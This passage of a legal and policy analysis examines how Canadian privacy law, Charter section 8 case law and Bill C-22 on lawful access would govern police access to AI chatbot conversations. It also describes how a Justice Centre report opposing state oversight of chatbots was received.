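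Diab favours requiring a warrant. He points to a passage in *Marakah* where Chief Justice Beverley McLachlin suggested that police would need one to read messages that a complainant had given them, although that passage did not decide the case and she did not explain her reasons. Diab argues that a warrant protects wrongly accused people because an independent person must check that the report is credible and that a crime probably occurred.

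Under his rule, an officer who received a referral from OpenAI could hear a short description of the threat but would need a judge's permission to read the transcript, except in an emergency. The delay could be dangerous if the threat was real, but the requirement would also protect harmless users from having an officer read months of their conversations.

The older case of *R. v. Buhay* (2003) supports Diab. Security guards at a bus station smelled marijuana coming from a rented locker, opened it and called the police, who took the drugs without a warrant. The Court held that the guards were not agents of the state but that the police had violated section 8, and it excluded the evidence. So police are not necessarily entitled to take what a private party has found.

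#### How a reporting duty would fare

A reporting duty would remove much of this uncertainty, because Parliament would be requiring companies to disclose conversations. A court would probably treat that as a seizure by the state and could strike down the law if the seizure was unreasonable. Hannaford is therefore right that Parliament cannot avoid section 8 by having OpenAI disclose the conversations.

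He goes too far in implying that disclosure without a judge's approval always violates the Charter. In *R. v. Tse* (2012), the Supreme Court considered a law that let police wiretap without a warrant when they needed to act immediately to prevent serious harm. The Court accepted that Parliament could create such a power for real emergencies, but struck down the law because it didn't require anyone to tell the targets afterwards that police had listened to them.

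A reporting duty modelled on that ruling would cover only serious and urgent threats and would require someone to notify the user later. A duty to report anything "concerning" would be much harder to defend. Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, told 620 CKRM that Parliament would have to draft a reporting law narrowly. She expected its threshold to be close to the one OpenAI said it already used. If she is right, a law that satisfies the Charter might not have required OpenAI to report the Tumbler Ridge shooter.

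### Would a public chatbot protect users better than OpenAI?

Supporters of public AI can argue that the Charter is a reason to prefer it. A user has no Charter claim against OpenAI for reading a conversation, but might have one against a government agency that did the same. Public-sector privacy laws would also limit what the agency could collect and share.

The Supreme Court has applied section 8 when one part of the state passes private information to another. In *R. v. Dyment* (1988), a doctor collected blood from an injured driver and gave it to a police officer who had not asked for it. The Court held that the officer's taking the sample was an unreasonable seizure because the doctor had collected it for medical purposes. By the same logic, a public agency that stored users' conversations to run a chatbot could not freely pass them to the RCMP. This contradicts Hannaford's claim that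 the line between private use and state oversight "disappears" under state ownership.

But the Charter might not apply to the operator. Sanders and Schneier want universities to help run public AI, and in 1990 the Supreme Court held that Ontario universities were too independent of government for the Charter to apply to their retirement policies. Alberta's Court of Appeal has since applied the Charter to a university's regulation of student speech, and it can also apply to institutions that deliver a specific government program. It is therefore unclear whether it would apply to a university running a national chatbot. Parliament could settle the question by stating in the law creating the service that section 8 standards apply.

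Public-sector privacy law has gaps too. The federal Privacy Act lets an agency disclose personal information to certain investigative bodies that ask in writing. After *Spencer*, that permission probably does not give police a power to search, but officials might still rely on it for years before a court stopped them. OpenAI is also subject to privacy law. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its counterparts in Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta jointly investigated ChatGPT under private-sector privacy laws.

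Hannaford could also cite *R. v. Mills* (2019), in which a police officer posed online as a 14-year-old girl and exchanged messages with an adult man. According to Diab, three judges reasoned that the man had no privacy in the conversation because the officer was directly taking part in it. A government lawyer might argue that someone who types to a state chatbot is likewise talking to the state. The comparison is weak, because a person asking a public service for help with a novel is not sending the text to the police. But no court is known to have rejected the argument, and a law creating a public chatbot would need to rule it out.

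#### Models that users run themselves

Supporters have a more complete answer in an openly released public model such as Apertus, because people who run it on their own computers do not have to rely on the state's restraint for their privacy.

Few people would run the model on their own computers at first. A model with 70 billion parameters needs about 140 gigabytes of memory at the usual two bytes per parameter, or about 35 gigabytes if the user compresses it heavily. Most home computers have less. Smaller models run on an ordinary laptop but give worse answers. The essay on Schneier on Security describes free consumer chatbots that run on Apertus, but users of a hosted chatbot again have to ask who can read their conversations. Local use therefore protects people who know how to set it up and care enough to do so. They could also switch to a local model if a public service began reading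 chats, which they could not do with a closed model.

#### Companies already read chats

A Canadian who uses ChatGPT has already given up a good deal of privacy, since OpenAI's employees read some flagged conversations. American authorities can also demand users' data from OpenAI under American law, and section 8 of the Charter does not restrain them. Someone who objects to a state chatbot on privacy grounds has to explain why the current arrangement is better.

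The best reply is that the state can do more harm than a company with what it learns. OpenAI can close an account, while a government can arrest someone or use a conversation in an immigration file. Hannaford could add that a company's intrusion does not justify one by the government. This is a strong argument against giving police access to chats, but a weaker one against a public service that stores little and keeps police out, because users might be less exposed there than they are now.

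### A novelist's request

Suppose a novelist in Halifax asks a chatbot to write a scene from the point of view of a teenage boy who carries a rifle into his school. To get the details right, she also asks how long police took to arrive at real school shootings.

With ChatGPT today, her messages go to OpenAI's servers. If software there flags them, an employee may read them and decide whether she is dangerous. The reviewer would probably see her earlier requests about chapters and characters and do nothing. However, the looser referral criteria that O'Leary described in February make the novelist's risk of referral somewhat higher than in 2025. Police could obtain the chats with a court order, but they would have no reason to know about them. Other people's lawsuits can also affect her. In 2025 a New York court made OpenAI keep chats that users had deleted, because newspapers suing it over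 copyright wanted them as evidence.

Under a reporting duty, the same software and employees would handle her request, but the company might face a penalty for missing a threat. Geist (2026) warns that making AI companies liable for failing to report would encourage them to watch users more closely. More employees might then read her draft, even if nobody sent it to the police. If the company did report her, an officer would receive a violent scene and a question about response times, perhaps without the rest of the novel. Diab argues in *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?* that AI providers lack the context to know when a threat is real. A phone call might resolve the matter, but the police could keep a record of the contact.

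A state-hosted service could treat her better or worse than OpenAI does. If it deleted chats at the end of each session and did not screen them, almost nobody could see the scene. If it copied OpenAI's system, a public employee would read the scene rather than a private one. In the situation Hannaford fears, the police could search the stored chats whenever they liked. She would have a good case under section 8 of the Charter, but she would probably never find out about the search, which is a serious weakness in relying on the Charter. Most section 8 cases come from people charged with a crime, because they are the ones who learn that they were searched.

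If she runs an open model on her own laptop, no operator sees her chats. The model might refuse to write the scene, but it would not send her request to anyone. Police would need to obtain the laptop to read the chats, and the Supreme Court requires specific authorization from a judge to search a computer. Someone planning a real attack would have the same privacy.

How exposed a user's chats are depends on whether the operator keeps them, whether anyone screens them, and when the police can get them. Ownership affects who makes those decisions but doesn't determine what they decide.

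### Do people censor themselves?

Hannaford also claims that users who think someone is watching will stop asking certain questions, even if nobody reads their chats. Researchers call this a chilling effect. He predicts less innovation and weaker democratic debate, and supports the prediction with one survey of American writers.

#### The PEN survey

PEN America, a writers' organization that campaigns for free expression, commissioned the survey from the FDR Group, a research firm. A little over 520 writers answered online in October 2013, four months after Edward Snowden's disclosures about the National Security Agency (NSA). The survey asked how they felt about government surveillance and whether they had changed their behaviour because of it.

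Hannaford reports that 85 percent of respondents were worried about surveillance, 66 percent disapproved of the government's collection of telephone and internet data, and 16 percent had avoided writing or speaking about a topic. Only the last figure is about self-censorship, because people can worry without changing what they do. Sixteen percent is a substantial minority, but more than four in five did not say they had avoided a topic.

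The sample came from PEN's members, and people who join a free-expression group probably care more about surveillance than other writers do. Those who cared most may also have been more likely to answer. The survey had no baseline from before the disclosures, and respondents had to judge their own motives. It is evidence that some writers believed they were censoring themselves, but not of how common this was among the public.

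#### Studies of what people did

The legal scholar Jonathon Penney avoided the problem of self-reporting by measuring Wikipedia traffic. In *Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use* (2016), he studied 48 English-language articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs. He took the subjects from a list of keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. He compared monthly views over 32 months, before and after the NSA stories broke in June 2013.

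Views of these articles fell by roughly 20 to 30 percent in June 2013, depending on the measure. They had been rising before the disclosures and declined afterwards. Penney found no comparable change in other groups of articles, so a general fall in Wikipedia use is an unlikely explanation. This is much better evidence than the PEN survey, because reading an encyclopedia article about terrorism is lawful and the readers did not know they were part of a study.

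It is still limited because page views do not identify the readers or their reasons, and because interest in terrorism rises and falls with the news. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker's study of Google searches in several countries suggests a smaller effect in the same direction. Searches for terms people thought might get them in trouble with the government fell by a few percent after the disclosures.

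A later survey by Penney, published in 2017, is more relevant to the choice between a company and the state. More than 1,200 American internet users said how they would react to hypothetical situations. They said government surveillance and personal legal threats would discourage them more than surveillance by companies would. This supports Hannaford's view that people would be more guarded with a state chatbot than with ChatGPT, although what people say they would do is weaker evidence than what they do.

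#### What is known about chatbot users

In a study published in 2025, Jabari Kwesi and colleagues at Duke University interviewed 21 Americans who used general-purpose chatbots for mental health support. Some wrongly believed that the laws protecting medical records also covered their chats. The sample is too small to show how common this mistake is, but it suggests that some people confide in chatbots partly because they misunderstand their legal protections. Better information about OpenAI's existing practices could therefore make users more cautious even without a new law.

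A chilling effect matters for safety as well as free expression. Someone who has frightening thoughts but no intention of acting on them may confide in a chatbot because no person is listening. If they expect a police visit, they may tell no one. A chilling effect could also stop a few people from researching an attack, but studies of web traffic cannot separate them from the many who were only curious.

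Hannaford's evidence is more relevant to a reporting duty than to public AI. A duty that covered every chatbot would leave worried users with few alternatives besides running a model on their own computer. If Canada offered a public chatbot alongside the private ones, people who distrusted the government could keep using ChatGPT, as long as the police had no easier access to it than before.

Researchers could test his prediction directly using the events of February 2026, when Canadians suddenly learned from the news that OpenAI's staff read some conversations and could call the police. With anonymized usage data, they could do what Penney did with Wikipedia and check whether Canadians asked fewer questions about violence, drugs or mental illness afterward. No such study appears to have been published, and OpenAI has the data needed for one.

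## Bill C-22 and police access to data held by AI companies

Hannaford's last argument concerns Bill C-22, a general bill on lawful access, meaning the legal powers police and intelligence agencies use to obtain digital data. He concedes that the government has not presented the bill as a response to mass shootings. He includes it because he thinks its definitions are broad enough to cover companies like OpenAI, and that it would give police "much broader powers" to extract information about those companies' users.

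### A bill that began before the shooting

The government introduced the first version of the lawful access measures in June 2025, the month OpenAI banned the shooter's account, as part of Bill C-2, the Strong Borders Act, which also covered immigration and border security. C-2 met so much opposition that the government moved the immigration and border measures into Bill C-12, which has passed, and lawful access into C-22. In the House debate of 13 April, which openparliament.ca's *Lawful Access Act, 2026* (2026) reproduces, Liberal MP Kevin Lamoureux blamed the Conservatives for the delay.

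Hannaford traces earlier attempts at such a law to 2005, so he does not present the bill as a product of the shooting. But he wrongly claims that the government has not framed it as a solution to "other specific crimes". Lamoureux spoke at length about extortion, and the Government of Canada's background paper, *Supporting Authorized Access to Information Act* (2026), lists online sexual abuse, fraud, terrorism and foreign interference.

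Part 1 of the bill changes the powers that police and the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS) use to get data. Part 2 creates a separate statute under which the government could require companies to build and maintain the technical means to hand over data. C-2 would also have let police demand some customer information from any business without going to a judge. C-22 lets police make such a demand only to telecommunications companies, and only to find out whether they serve a particular account. OpenAI is probably not legally a telecommunications company, so police could not make this demand to it.

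### Which companies the bill covers

AI companies are electronic service providers under the bill, as Hannaford says. As introduced, Parliament of Canada's *Lawful Access Act, 2026* (2026) defines an electronic service as any service that involves creating, storing, processing or transmitting information in digital form. A provider is anyone who offers such a service to people in Canada or does business in the country. That covers ChatGPT and almost every website. The definition also includes governments and their agencies, so a public Canadian chatbot of the kind Sanders and Schneier want would probably come under the same rules.

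The label by itself imposes few duties. If the public safety minister asks, a provider must help test equipment that could give police access to information, but the testing must not expose anyone's personal information. Cabinet could impose heavier duties on core providers, requiring them to develop systems for extracting data that police are legally allowed to obtain, install equipment for that purpose, and retain metadata.

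Core providers are the classes of company listed in a schedule to the new statute, and the schedule is empty. Cabinet can add a class by regulation, without another vote in Parliament, and can define it by the type of service or the number of Canadian users. It could, for example, add companies whose chatbots have more than a million users in Canada. The Government of Canada expects the list to include traditional telecommunications companies, satellite providers "and others", and its background paper does not mention AI companies.

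The minister could also order a single provider, core or not, to do anything a regulation could require. The Intelligence Commissioner, a retired judge who reviews certain national security decisions, would first have to find the minister's conclusions reasonable. Under the original text, the company could not tell anyone about the order, so OpenAI could be subject to one without its users knowing. The minister would have to publish an annual report giving the number of orders and the classes of company involved, but could redact it.

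Neither route gives police a new right to read chats. The Government of Canada writes that Part 2 "does not create new authorities" to intercept communications or obtain information, and the bill's text supports this. Part 2 also doesn't require companies to look for dangerous users. It could make searches easier, which may well lead to more of them, but police would still need a legal power from outside Part 2.

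Most of those powers are in the Criminal Code, which Part 1 amends, and don't depend on the definition of an electronic service provider that worries Hannaford. The new order for subscriber information, the details that identify an account holder, applies to any "person who provides services to the public", according to the law firm Fasken's *The Government of Canada Introduces Bill C-22* (2026). It would cover hotels and gyms, and it would cover OpenAI even if Parliament narrowed that definition.

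### Which data the lower standard covers

Police applying for data usually have to show either reasonable grounds to suspect, meaning a reasonable possibility, or reasonable grounds to believe, meaning a reasonable probability. In his summary, Hannaford writes that the bill lowers the standard for subscriber information from belief to suspicion. In the body of the report, he says the same of metadata and adds that judges will be able to issue search warrants on the mere possibility of a crime.

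Hannaford is right about subscriber information. Police now normally need a general production order, which requires reasonable grounds to believe that someone has committed or will commit an offence and that the data will provide evidence of it. Under the new order, they would need only reasonable grounds to suspect an offence and to suspect that the information "will assist in the investigation". Hannaford doesn't mention the change from providing evidence to assisting the investigation, but it matters too, because plenty of information can help an investigator without being evidence in court.

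The standard for metadata was already reasonable suspicion before C-22. Since 2014, the Criminal Code has had a separate order for transmission data, which covers the origin, destination, time, duration and size of a communication but not its content. C-22 reprints the application form for production orders with the new words marked, and the unmarked words already require reasonable grounds to suspect for transmission data orders. The same standard applies to orders for location data. Hannaford's footnote defines metadata broadly enough to include names and billing details, which may be why he merged the two categories.

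His statement about search warrants is mistaken. The bill rewrites the opening of the Criminal Code's section on search warrants but keeps the words "reasonable grounds to believe". It also adds some protection. A judge would need the same grounds to authorize police to examine data on a seized computer. Police would normally have to give the person under investigation a copy of the warrant, although a judge could waive or postpone this.

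Rhéal Fortin of the Bloc Québécois told the House in April that the new standard was so low that "there is hardly any threshold at all". His worry is reasonable for subscriber information, but police would still have to satisfy a judge or justice under oath. Hannaford acknowledges this near the end of his discussion, after warning in his abstract of access "without adequate judicial oversight".

### An example: one chatbot account

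Suppose a shop owner in Calgary gets an extortion demand by email. An informant tells police that the sender wrote it with a chatbot and gives them the sender's username. The police want to know who holds the account, when and where that person used it, and what they typed.

| Data | What it includes here | Who may order it | Standard now | Standard under C-22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subscriber information | Name, email address, account number, dates of service, devices | Judge or justice | Reasonable grounds to believe | Reasonable grounds to suspect |
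| Metadata (transmission data) | IP addresses, times and lengths of sessions | Judge or justice | Reasonable grounds to suspect | Reasonable grounds to suspect |
| Chat content | The user's messages and the chatbot's replies | Judge or justice | Reasonable grounds to believe | Reasonable grounds to believe |

The email shows that someone probably committed a crime, so the police would meet either standard on that point. However, if the informant is unreliable, a judge might find a link between the account and the extortion possible but not probable. In that case, the police would probably not get the name under current law but probably would under C-22.

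The police still could not read the chats, but with a name they could check whether the account holder knew the shop owner or had a record of extortion. What they found might raise their suspicion to the belief that a judge requires before letting them read the chats. If the informant was wrong, the police would have identified an innocent person and perhaps looked into their life. This part of Hannaford's objection still holds after the corrections, and *Spencer* supports it.

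The bill would also let police seize subscriber information or transmission data without an order if they had the grounds for one but no time to get it. Because OpenAI is an American company, a judge could authorize police to request either kind of data from it under a new procedure for foreign companies. The procedure requires only suspicion and doesn't cover chat content. Since police would be sending a request rather than an order, OpenAI's obligation to answer would depend on American law or on an agreement between Canada and the United States.

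### Information that a company volunteers

None of these orders would have helped in June 2025, because the police did not know about the shooter's account and had no reason to ask. Hannaford overlooks another clause of C-22, which deals with information that a company volunteers.

Under the clause, police do not need a warrant or production order to receive and act on information if someone who lawfully has it volunteers it, or if a law, including a foreign one, requires that person to provide it. An OpenAI referral to the RCMP would fall under the first case, and a report under a future reporting duty would fall under the second.

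The clause begins with "for greater certainty", which drafters use when they regard a provision as restating the law. The courts have not settled whether it does, and a judge could still decide that section 8 requires a warrant. Until then, an officer who received a transcript from OpenAI could rely on the statute.

This clause supports Hannaford's fear of disclosure outside the warrant process much better than the change in thresholds does. But it does not require companies to report anyone, and it may do little to encourage them to. The bill protects companies from lawsuits when they voluntarily give police information that the police asked for, but the wording does not clearly cover companies that report someone without being asked.

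### What the House changed

The House of Commons sent the bill to its public safety committee on 20 April, two weeks before the Justice Centre released Hannaford's report. The committee finished on 18 June. Osman (2026) reports in *Liberals force controversial lawful access bill through the House* that the government had used its majority to limit debate and that MPs voted on amendments until well after midnight.

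The bill passed the House the same day. California Insider's *House of Commons to Rise for Summer After Passing Lawful Access Bill* reported that the government put it into a single motion with several others, including one to recognize Arab Heritage Month. The motion passed "on division", meaning members noted their disagreement but nobody counted votes. Green leader Elizabeth May and Jennie Kwan of the NDP stood to record their opposition.

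Hannaford's description of the retention power was accurate in May but is now out of date. The committee's report, the House of Commons' *Bill C-22, An Act respecting lawful access* (2026), cut the maximum retention period from one year to six months. Under the amended bill, cabinet could require companies to keep a category of metadata only if it was satisfied that the category "and all its elements" were essential for effective and timely investigations. This test is stricter than the original list of factors to consider, but cabinet would decide whether its own regulations met it.

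A six-month retention period would sometimes be too short for the police. A company that kept metadata only for the required period would have deleted the June 2025 records of the shooter's first account before the attack. A one-year rule would have preserved them, but it would also have preserved the records of every other user.

The committee made several smaller changes related to Hannaford's complaints about secrecy and scope. A ministerial order could last no more than two years, and the minister would have to send a copy to the agency that reviews national security activities. A company could ask the minister for permission to reveal that it was under an order. The judge would also have to specify which subscriber information a company must produce, whereas the original text called for "all" of it.

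### The dispute over metadata retention

The government argues that Part 2 is needed because police often have a legal right to data that a company has no means of supplying. According to the Government of Canada, the only existing requirement to set up access is a 1995 licence condition for voice telephone services, and other companies help voluntarily. A company may be unable to retrieve the data in time or send it securely in a usable form, so investigations stall or never begin. Lamoureux told the House that police across the country supported the bill and that Canada was the only member of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance with the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand, without a lawful access law.

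The argument is plausible for a small messaging service or an internet provider with old equipment. But the background paper gives no figures and does not suggest that AI companies have been unable to comply. The RCMP said in September that every company asked for data in the Tumbler Ridge investigation had provided it. Large chatbot companies already keep users' chats and account records in searchable form, because their products depend on them.

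Requiring companies to retain data goes further than requiring technical readiness, because it determines what data will exist when police seek it. Under the bill, cabinet may not require a company to keep anything that would reveal the content of communications, a person's web browsing history or their social media activities. What someone types into a chatbot is content, so cabinet could not make OpenAI store conversations. It could make the company store the times at which a person used ChatGPT and the IP addresses they connected from. Hannaford doesn't mention the exclusions, but he is right that such records can expose a person's habits. Even without the conversations, they could show that someone used a chatbot at three in the morning every night for a month.

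Michael Geist, whom Hannaford quotes on retention, objects that companies would have to keep these records about all their users, including those not suspected of a crime. By November he also objected that public safety officials want companies to keep data they do not collect today, such as the signals between phones and cell towers. According to Geist (2026), in *Doubling Down on Metadata*, the officials told senators that limiting retention to data already collected "would undermine one of the key goals of the legislation".

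Richard Burchill, an RCMP assistant commissioner, told the senators that metadata passes through every electronic service provider's systems. He said it would be a problem for what police were "trying to accomplish with the bill" if a provider said that collecting metadata did not fit its business model. Geist concludes that such a company would have to start collecting the data or leave Canada. His conclusion is fair for any company that cabinet designates, but cabinet has not designated any and could exempt services of this kind.

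The distinction matters more for some chatbots than for others. OpenAI already collects a lot of metadata, so a retention rule might change only how long the company keeps it. A service that attracted users by keeping no logs would have to change its design. That could include a public Canadian chatbot that protected its users by deleting everything after each session. It could still delete the conversations but might have to keep a record of who had them and when.

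The Senate's national security committee rejected an amendment to restrict retention to data that companies already collect. The next day Senator Colin Deacon, who had proposed it, asked to reopen the debate because colleagues had told him they had not fully understood the amendment. Two senators who had voted against the amendment supported his motion, but it failed on a 6–6 tie. In the full Senate, a similar amendment failed by 38 votes to 32.

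Baltej Dhillon, the bill's Senate sponsor, called metadata retention "the essential part of this bill". Geist replies that C-2 did not include it. The government says C-2 required it implicitly and C-22 only makes the requirement explicit. Neither account explains why the government could leave an essential power unstated in C-2, its first attempt.

### Encryption

The House committee also amended the bill so that a company need not decrypt a user's information unless it supplied the encryption and can undo it. This protects services such as Signal, a messaging app that cannot read its users' messages. It does little for users of an ordinary hosted chatbot, because the operator can usually read their messages. It would benefit a chatbot service that stored past chats under a key held only by the user, as the Swiss company Proton says its chatbot Lumo does.

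A company may also refuse to comply if doing so would create a "systemic vulnerability", a weakness that could let unauthorized people access secure information. The House excluded risks that affect only people already subject to a warrant or a similar authority. Critics of such exclusions argue that engineers cannot always weaken security for one person without weakening it for others.

On the last day of debate, Senator Yuen Pau Woo proposed a broader rule that would have barred the government from using Part 2 to make any provider decrypt information or weaken its protections. The Senate rejected it 49 to 13, with seven abstentions, according to *I Obviously Believe It Can* (Geist, 2026). Senator Tony Dean had argued that the change would erode a framework police had sought for more than 20 years, and also that it was unnecessary because the bill does not touch end-to-end encryption. When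 Senator Paula Simons said that it could not be both, Dean answered, "I obviously believe it can." His two claims are hard to reconcile if they concern the same services. He could have argued coherently that the amendment was redundant for apps like Signal but harmful where it covered companies that hold their own keys, which would include most chatbot companies.

Another senator, Pierre Dalphond, asked why Canada should demand less of large technology companies than the United States does, since the bill borrows its decryption language from a 1994 American statute. Geist points out that the American statute applies to telecommunications carriers and excludes information services, including electronic messaging. A chatbot would probably be excluded too, so C-22 would give Canada a power over AI companies that the American law does not provide.

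### The Senate's amendments and the final vote

The Senate committee adopted 11 amendments in November, eight of them with the government's support. The other three passed over Dhillon's objections, and each would address one of Hannaford's fears.

The most important Senate amendment would require cabinet and the minister to be satisfied that every obligation they impose on a company is "necessary and proportionate". It passed by 10 votes to 2. The House's "essential" test applies only to cabinet and only to retained metadata, while the Senate's would also cover equipment, technical systems and the minister's confidential orders. A measure that is useful to police could still be disproportionate if it intrudes too much on everyone else. For example, an order to rebuild a chatbot that millions of Canadians use might fail the test if it would help with only a handful of investigations.

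The committee also voted 8 to 5 to widen the definition of a systemic vulnerability. A company would no longer have to base its case on recognized international technical standards, and the risk that someone could alter data would count as a vulnerability. The third amendment, which passed 7 to 6, requires an annual report on how often police use the new subscriber information orders. The report would give Canadians some evidence of whether the lower standard had led to many more requests, but a total would not show how many of the people identified were innocent.

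The Senate passed the amended bill on 3 December by 58 votes to 6, with three abstentions, according to Geist. The amendments sent it back to the House, which can accept them, reject them or propose others. Both chambers must agree on the same wording before royal assent. The police powers in Part 1 would take effect 180 days after assent. Part 2 would take effect on a date chosen by cabinet, and no company would be a core provider until cabinet filled in the schedule.

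The government opposed the "necessary and proportionate" requirement in committee and has the votes to remove it in the House. Geist argues that if it does, it should explain which obligations it wants to impose without being able to show that they are necessary and proportionate. Companies can already ask the Federal Court to review an order, and a minister would have to set out the reasons for one to the Intelligence Commissioner anyway. This weakens the objection the government could raise, that companies would use the requirement to challenge every order in court and delay investigations.

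## How the report was received, and where other civil liberties groups stand

Many organizations opposed Bill C-22, but few people outside the Justice Centre seem to have noticed Hannaford's report. The only news story found about it appeared in the Western Standard, where Hannaford used to be opinion editor.

### Press coverage and replies

The Western Standard disclosed the connection by calling Hannaford its "retired" opinion editor. Its story is otherwise close to a rewrite of the Justice Centre's press release. It covers the same six concerns in the same order, repeats a quotation from Hannaford, and includes nobody from outside the organization. But it goes further than Hannaford did by attributing to him the argument that failures in existing institutions were "likely more relevant than technology access itself". Hannaford mentions that police had returned guns to the shooter's home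 but never weighs that against her use of ChatGPT.

The Justice Centre introduces Hannaford only as a veteran journalist and policy analyst. When the Western Standard hired him, it also described him as chief speechwriter to Conservative prime minister Stephen Harper from 2006 to 2015. Harper's government passed the 2014 law that set the suspicion standard for metadata, which Hannaford wrongly attributes to C-22. A speechwriter isn't responsible for every bill, but the report calls lawful access "a longstanding ambition" of federal governments, and readers might have wanted to know that he had worked for one of them.

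Hannaford also has a talk show, and the listing for WildTV's *Hannaford* still gives his Western Standard title for the 2026 season.

Web and news searches for the report's title, author and subject found no other coverage, republication or published criticism, and no reply from Nathan Sanders, Bruce Schneier, federal ministers, OpenAI or families in Tumbler Ridge. Such searches could miss a passing remark in Parliament. The people Hannaford criticizes may never have seen the report, so their silence is not evidence that he is right or wrong.

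### Carpay's article in the Epoch Times

John Carpay, the Justice Centre's president, made much the same case in the Epoch Times, a conservative newspaper founded by followers of the Falun Gong spiritual movement. The article gives his title, but he never mentions Hannaford or the report, even though several of his sentences match the report's summary almost word for word. A reader could mistake the article for independent support.

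Carpay says more than Hannaford about why privacy matters to people with nothing to hide. He grants, with some sarcasm, that government spying would reduce crime, and that listening to everyone's calls would have prevented terrorist plots and mass shootings. But he argues that people need privacy to explore ideas and make mistakes, and that it is worth having even if it allows some of these crimes. This argument is more candid than Hannaford's, but it is hard to reconcile with Carpay's later suggestion that government control of AI would have made no difference in Tumbler Ridge. If surveillance can prevent shootings in general, he needs to explain why it could not have prevented this one. He cites the eight-month gap and the returned guns, but both reasons have the weaknesses already described.

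He then cites Stalin, Mao, Hitler and Pol Pot, whose governments used surveillance to help kill tens of millions of people. Hannaford's worst Canadian example is the freezing of bank accounts. The dictators show how much harm a state can do with information about its citizens, which is a good reason to think about who might inherit a surveillance system. But they also controlled the courts, so their example is a poor guide to a system in which independent judges can refuse a police request. Carpay himself praises Canada's warrant system for striking "the right balance".

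Carpay also offers a different explanation for mass shootings. Hannaford notes that public discussion turned partly to the lack of mental health services in remote towns. Carpay lists declining mental health alongside family breakdown, fatherless homes, loneliness, the absence of real community and a loss of respect for human life. He gives no evidence that these caused the attack. Even if he is right about the causes, a measure can prevent an attack without addressing them, as taking a gun away from a lonely person might.

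The most important difference is that Carpay qualifies one of Hannaford's claims. Hannaford writes that nationalization and regulation "would normalize routine government access to private communications without judicial authorization". Carpay repeats the claim but says that whether access would require a judge's approval depends on "the specific implementation". His version is more accurate, because Parliament could create a public chatbot and require police to get a warrant before reading anyone's conversations. But the qualification also weakens his case for rejecting every such proposal, since some versions would avoid the harm he describes.

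Carpay is also more careful about C-22 and does not repeat Hannaford's mistaken claims about metadata and search warrants. But he leaves out Hannaford's concession that companies' own use of personal data may justify some regulation.

### What the Justice Centre said about C-22 and C-34

The Justice Centre was already campaigning against Bill C-22 when it published the report. In *Justice Centre launches national petition to stop Bill C-22*, it asked MPs to defeat the bill. By mid-May it had also sent Parliament a brief, according to LifeSiteNews' *Canadians warned about Liberal bill's 'serious threat to privacy rights'* (2026). LifeSiteNews, a socially conservative outlet, said the bill would let police search people's online activity "without a warrant". That is wrong about most of the bill's powers, which require an order from a judge or justice.

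The group also reposted *'Grave Threat to Privacy'*, an Epoch Times column on the technology companies that opposed Bill C-22. Meta had testified that the bill could turn private companies into an arm of the government's surveillance apparatus, which is similar to Hannaford's warning that AI companies would be "deputized".

After the government introduced Bill C-34 in June, the Justice Centre started a letter-writing campaign against that bill too. *Justice Centre launches national campaign opposing Bill C-34* warns that the bill will "effectively regulate what Canadians can say to AI chatbots". In the Epoch Times, Luke Neilson, the group's vice-president, acknowledged that the bill does not directly prohibit users from saying anything, but argued that companies' fear of penalties would limit what people could realistically discuss.

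In August the Justice Centre published a second report by Hannaford, this time on C-34. Most of it concerns the bill's ban on social media accounts for children under 16. He expects the ban would force adults to prove their age too. On chatbots, Hannaford (2026) repeats his arguments about monitoring and self-censorship, and adds that companies will offer "sanitized models" or leave the country. He recommends that Parliament reject the whole bill.

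But Hannaford also names some rules he would accept, which he had not done in May. He calls mandatory age checks on pornography sites "a targeted and defensible measure". He wants better enforcement of existing criminal law and clearer civil liability for "platform design choices that foreseeably harm children". Such liability could make companies design safer products without a new regulator or anyone sending conversations to the police. He writes about platforms in general, so it is unclear whether he would apply it to a chatbot that encouraged a user to attack a school.

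### Other opponents of Bill C-22

Many other groups shared Hannaford's opposition to C-22. On 21 April, two weeks before his report came out, a research centre at Toronto Metropolitan University and 13 other civil liberties and human rights groups asked the prime minister to withdraw the bill. In their letter, quoted in the Centre for Free Expression's *The Fed’s “Lawful Access” Bill C-22 is an Unprecedented Assault* (2026), they warned of a surveillance system that could affect every digital tool Canadians use.

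The Canadian Constitution Foundation, a legal charity that often litigates against government power, also opposes the bill. In its *PETITION*, the foundation cites section 8, as Hannaford does, and objects to the retention of metadata. OpenMedia, which campaigns for an open internet, urged senators in *Tell the Senate* to reform the bill rather than defeat it.

The Canadian Civil Liberties Association (CCLA), one of the country's oldest rights groups, raises a security problem that Hannaford barely touches. It argues that a system built to give police access cannot be reserved for police, because criminals and foreign governments will try to break into it. This has happened in the United States, where Chinese hackers broke into telephone companies and copied information related to court-ordered surveillance. The argument doesn't depend on distrust of the Canadian government, so it may persuade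 people who find Hannaford too suspicious of the state.

In November the UN human rights office issued an advisory opinion that several parts of Bill C-22 are inconsistent with international human rights standards, according to CCLA's *UN Human Rights Watchdog Finds Proposed Surveillance Law (Bill C-22) Runs Afoul* (2026). New Democrat MP Jenny Kwan had asked for the opinion, which does not bind Parliament.

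### Positions on regulating AI companies

The same organizations disagree with the Justice Centre, and to some extent with one another, about rules for AI companies. Several had taken a position before the shooting. On 21 January a group of civil society organizations opened a public consultation on AI because they thought the federal government's had been too short and too friendly to industry. ICLMG's *Civil Society Launches People’s Consultation on AI* (2026) includes a statement from the Canadian Union of Public Employees, which wants "strong laws and regulations" to protect workers, the public and the environment. OpenMedia's director complained in the same release that Ottawa was putting business interests ahead of human rights.

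The International Civil Liberties Monitoring Group (ICLMG), a coalition of 45 organizations formed after Canada passed its 2001 anti-terrorism law, opposes C-22 and has one of the most detailed plans for regulating AI. Its *People's Consultation on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asks for an independent regulator and a list of banned uses, including predicting from someone's personality that they will commit a crime and building facial recognition databases from photographs collected indiscriminately online. The coalition also wants the law to cover police and intelligence agencies. An earlier federal AI bill, which never passed, would have exempted technology under the control of the defence minister or the heads of Canada's spy agencies.

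In *Much Needed Online Safety Rules Must Not be Used as Backdoor* (2026), ICLMG supports one of C-34's aims, holding social media and chatbot companies accountable for harm, but objects that the bill's definition of terrorist content is so broad that it could suppress lawful protest and journalism.

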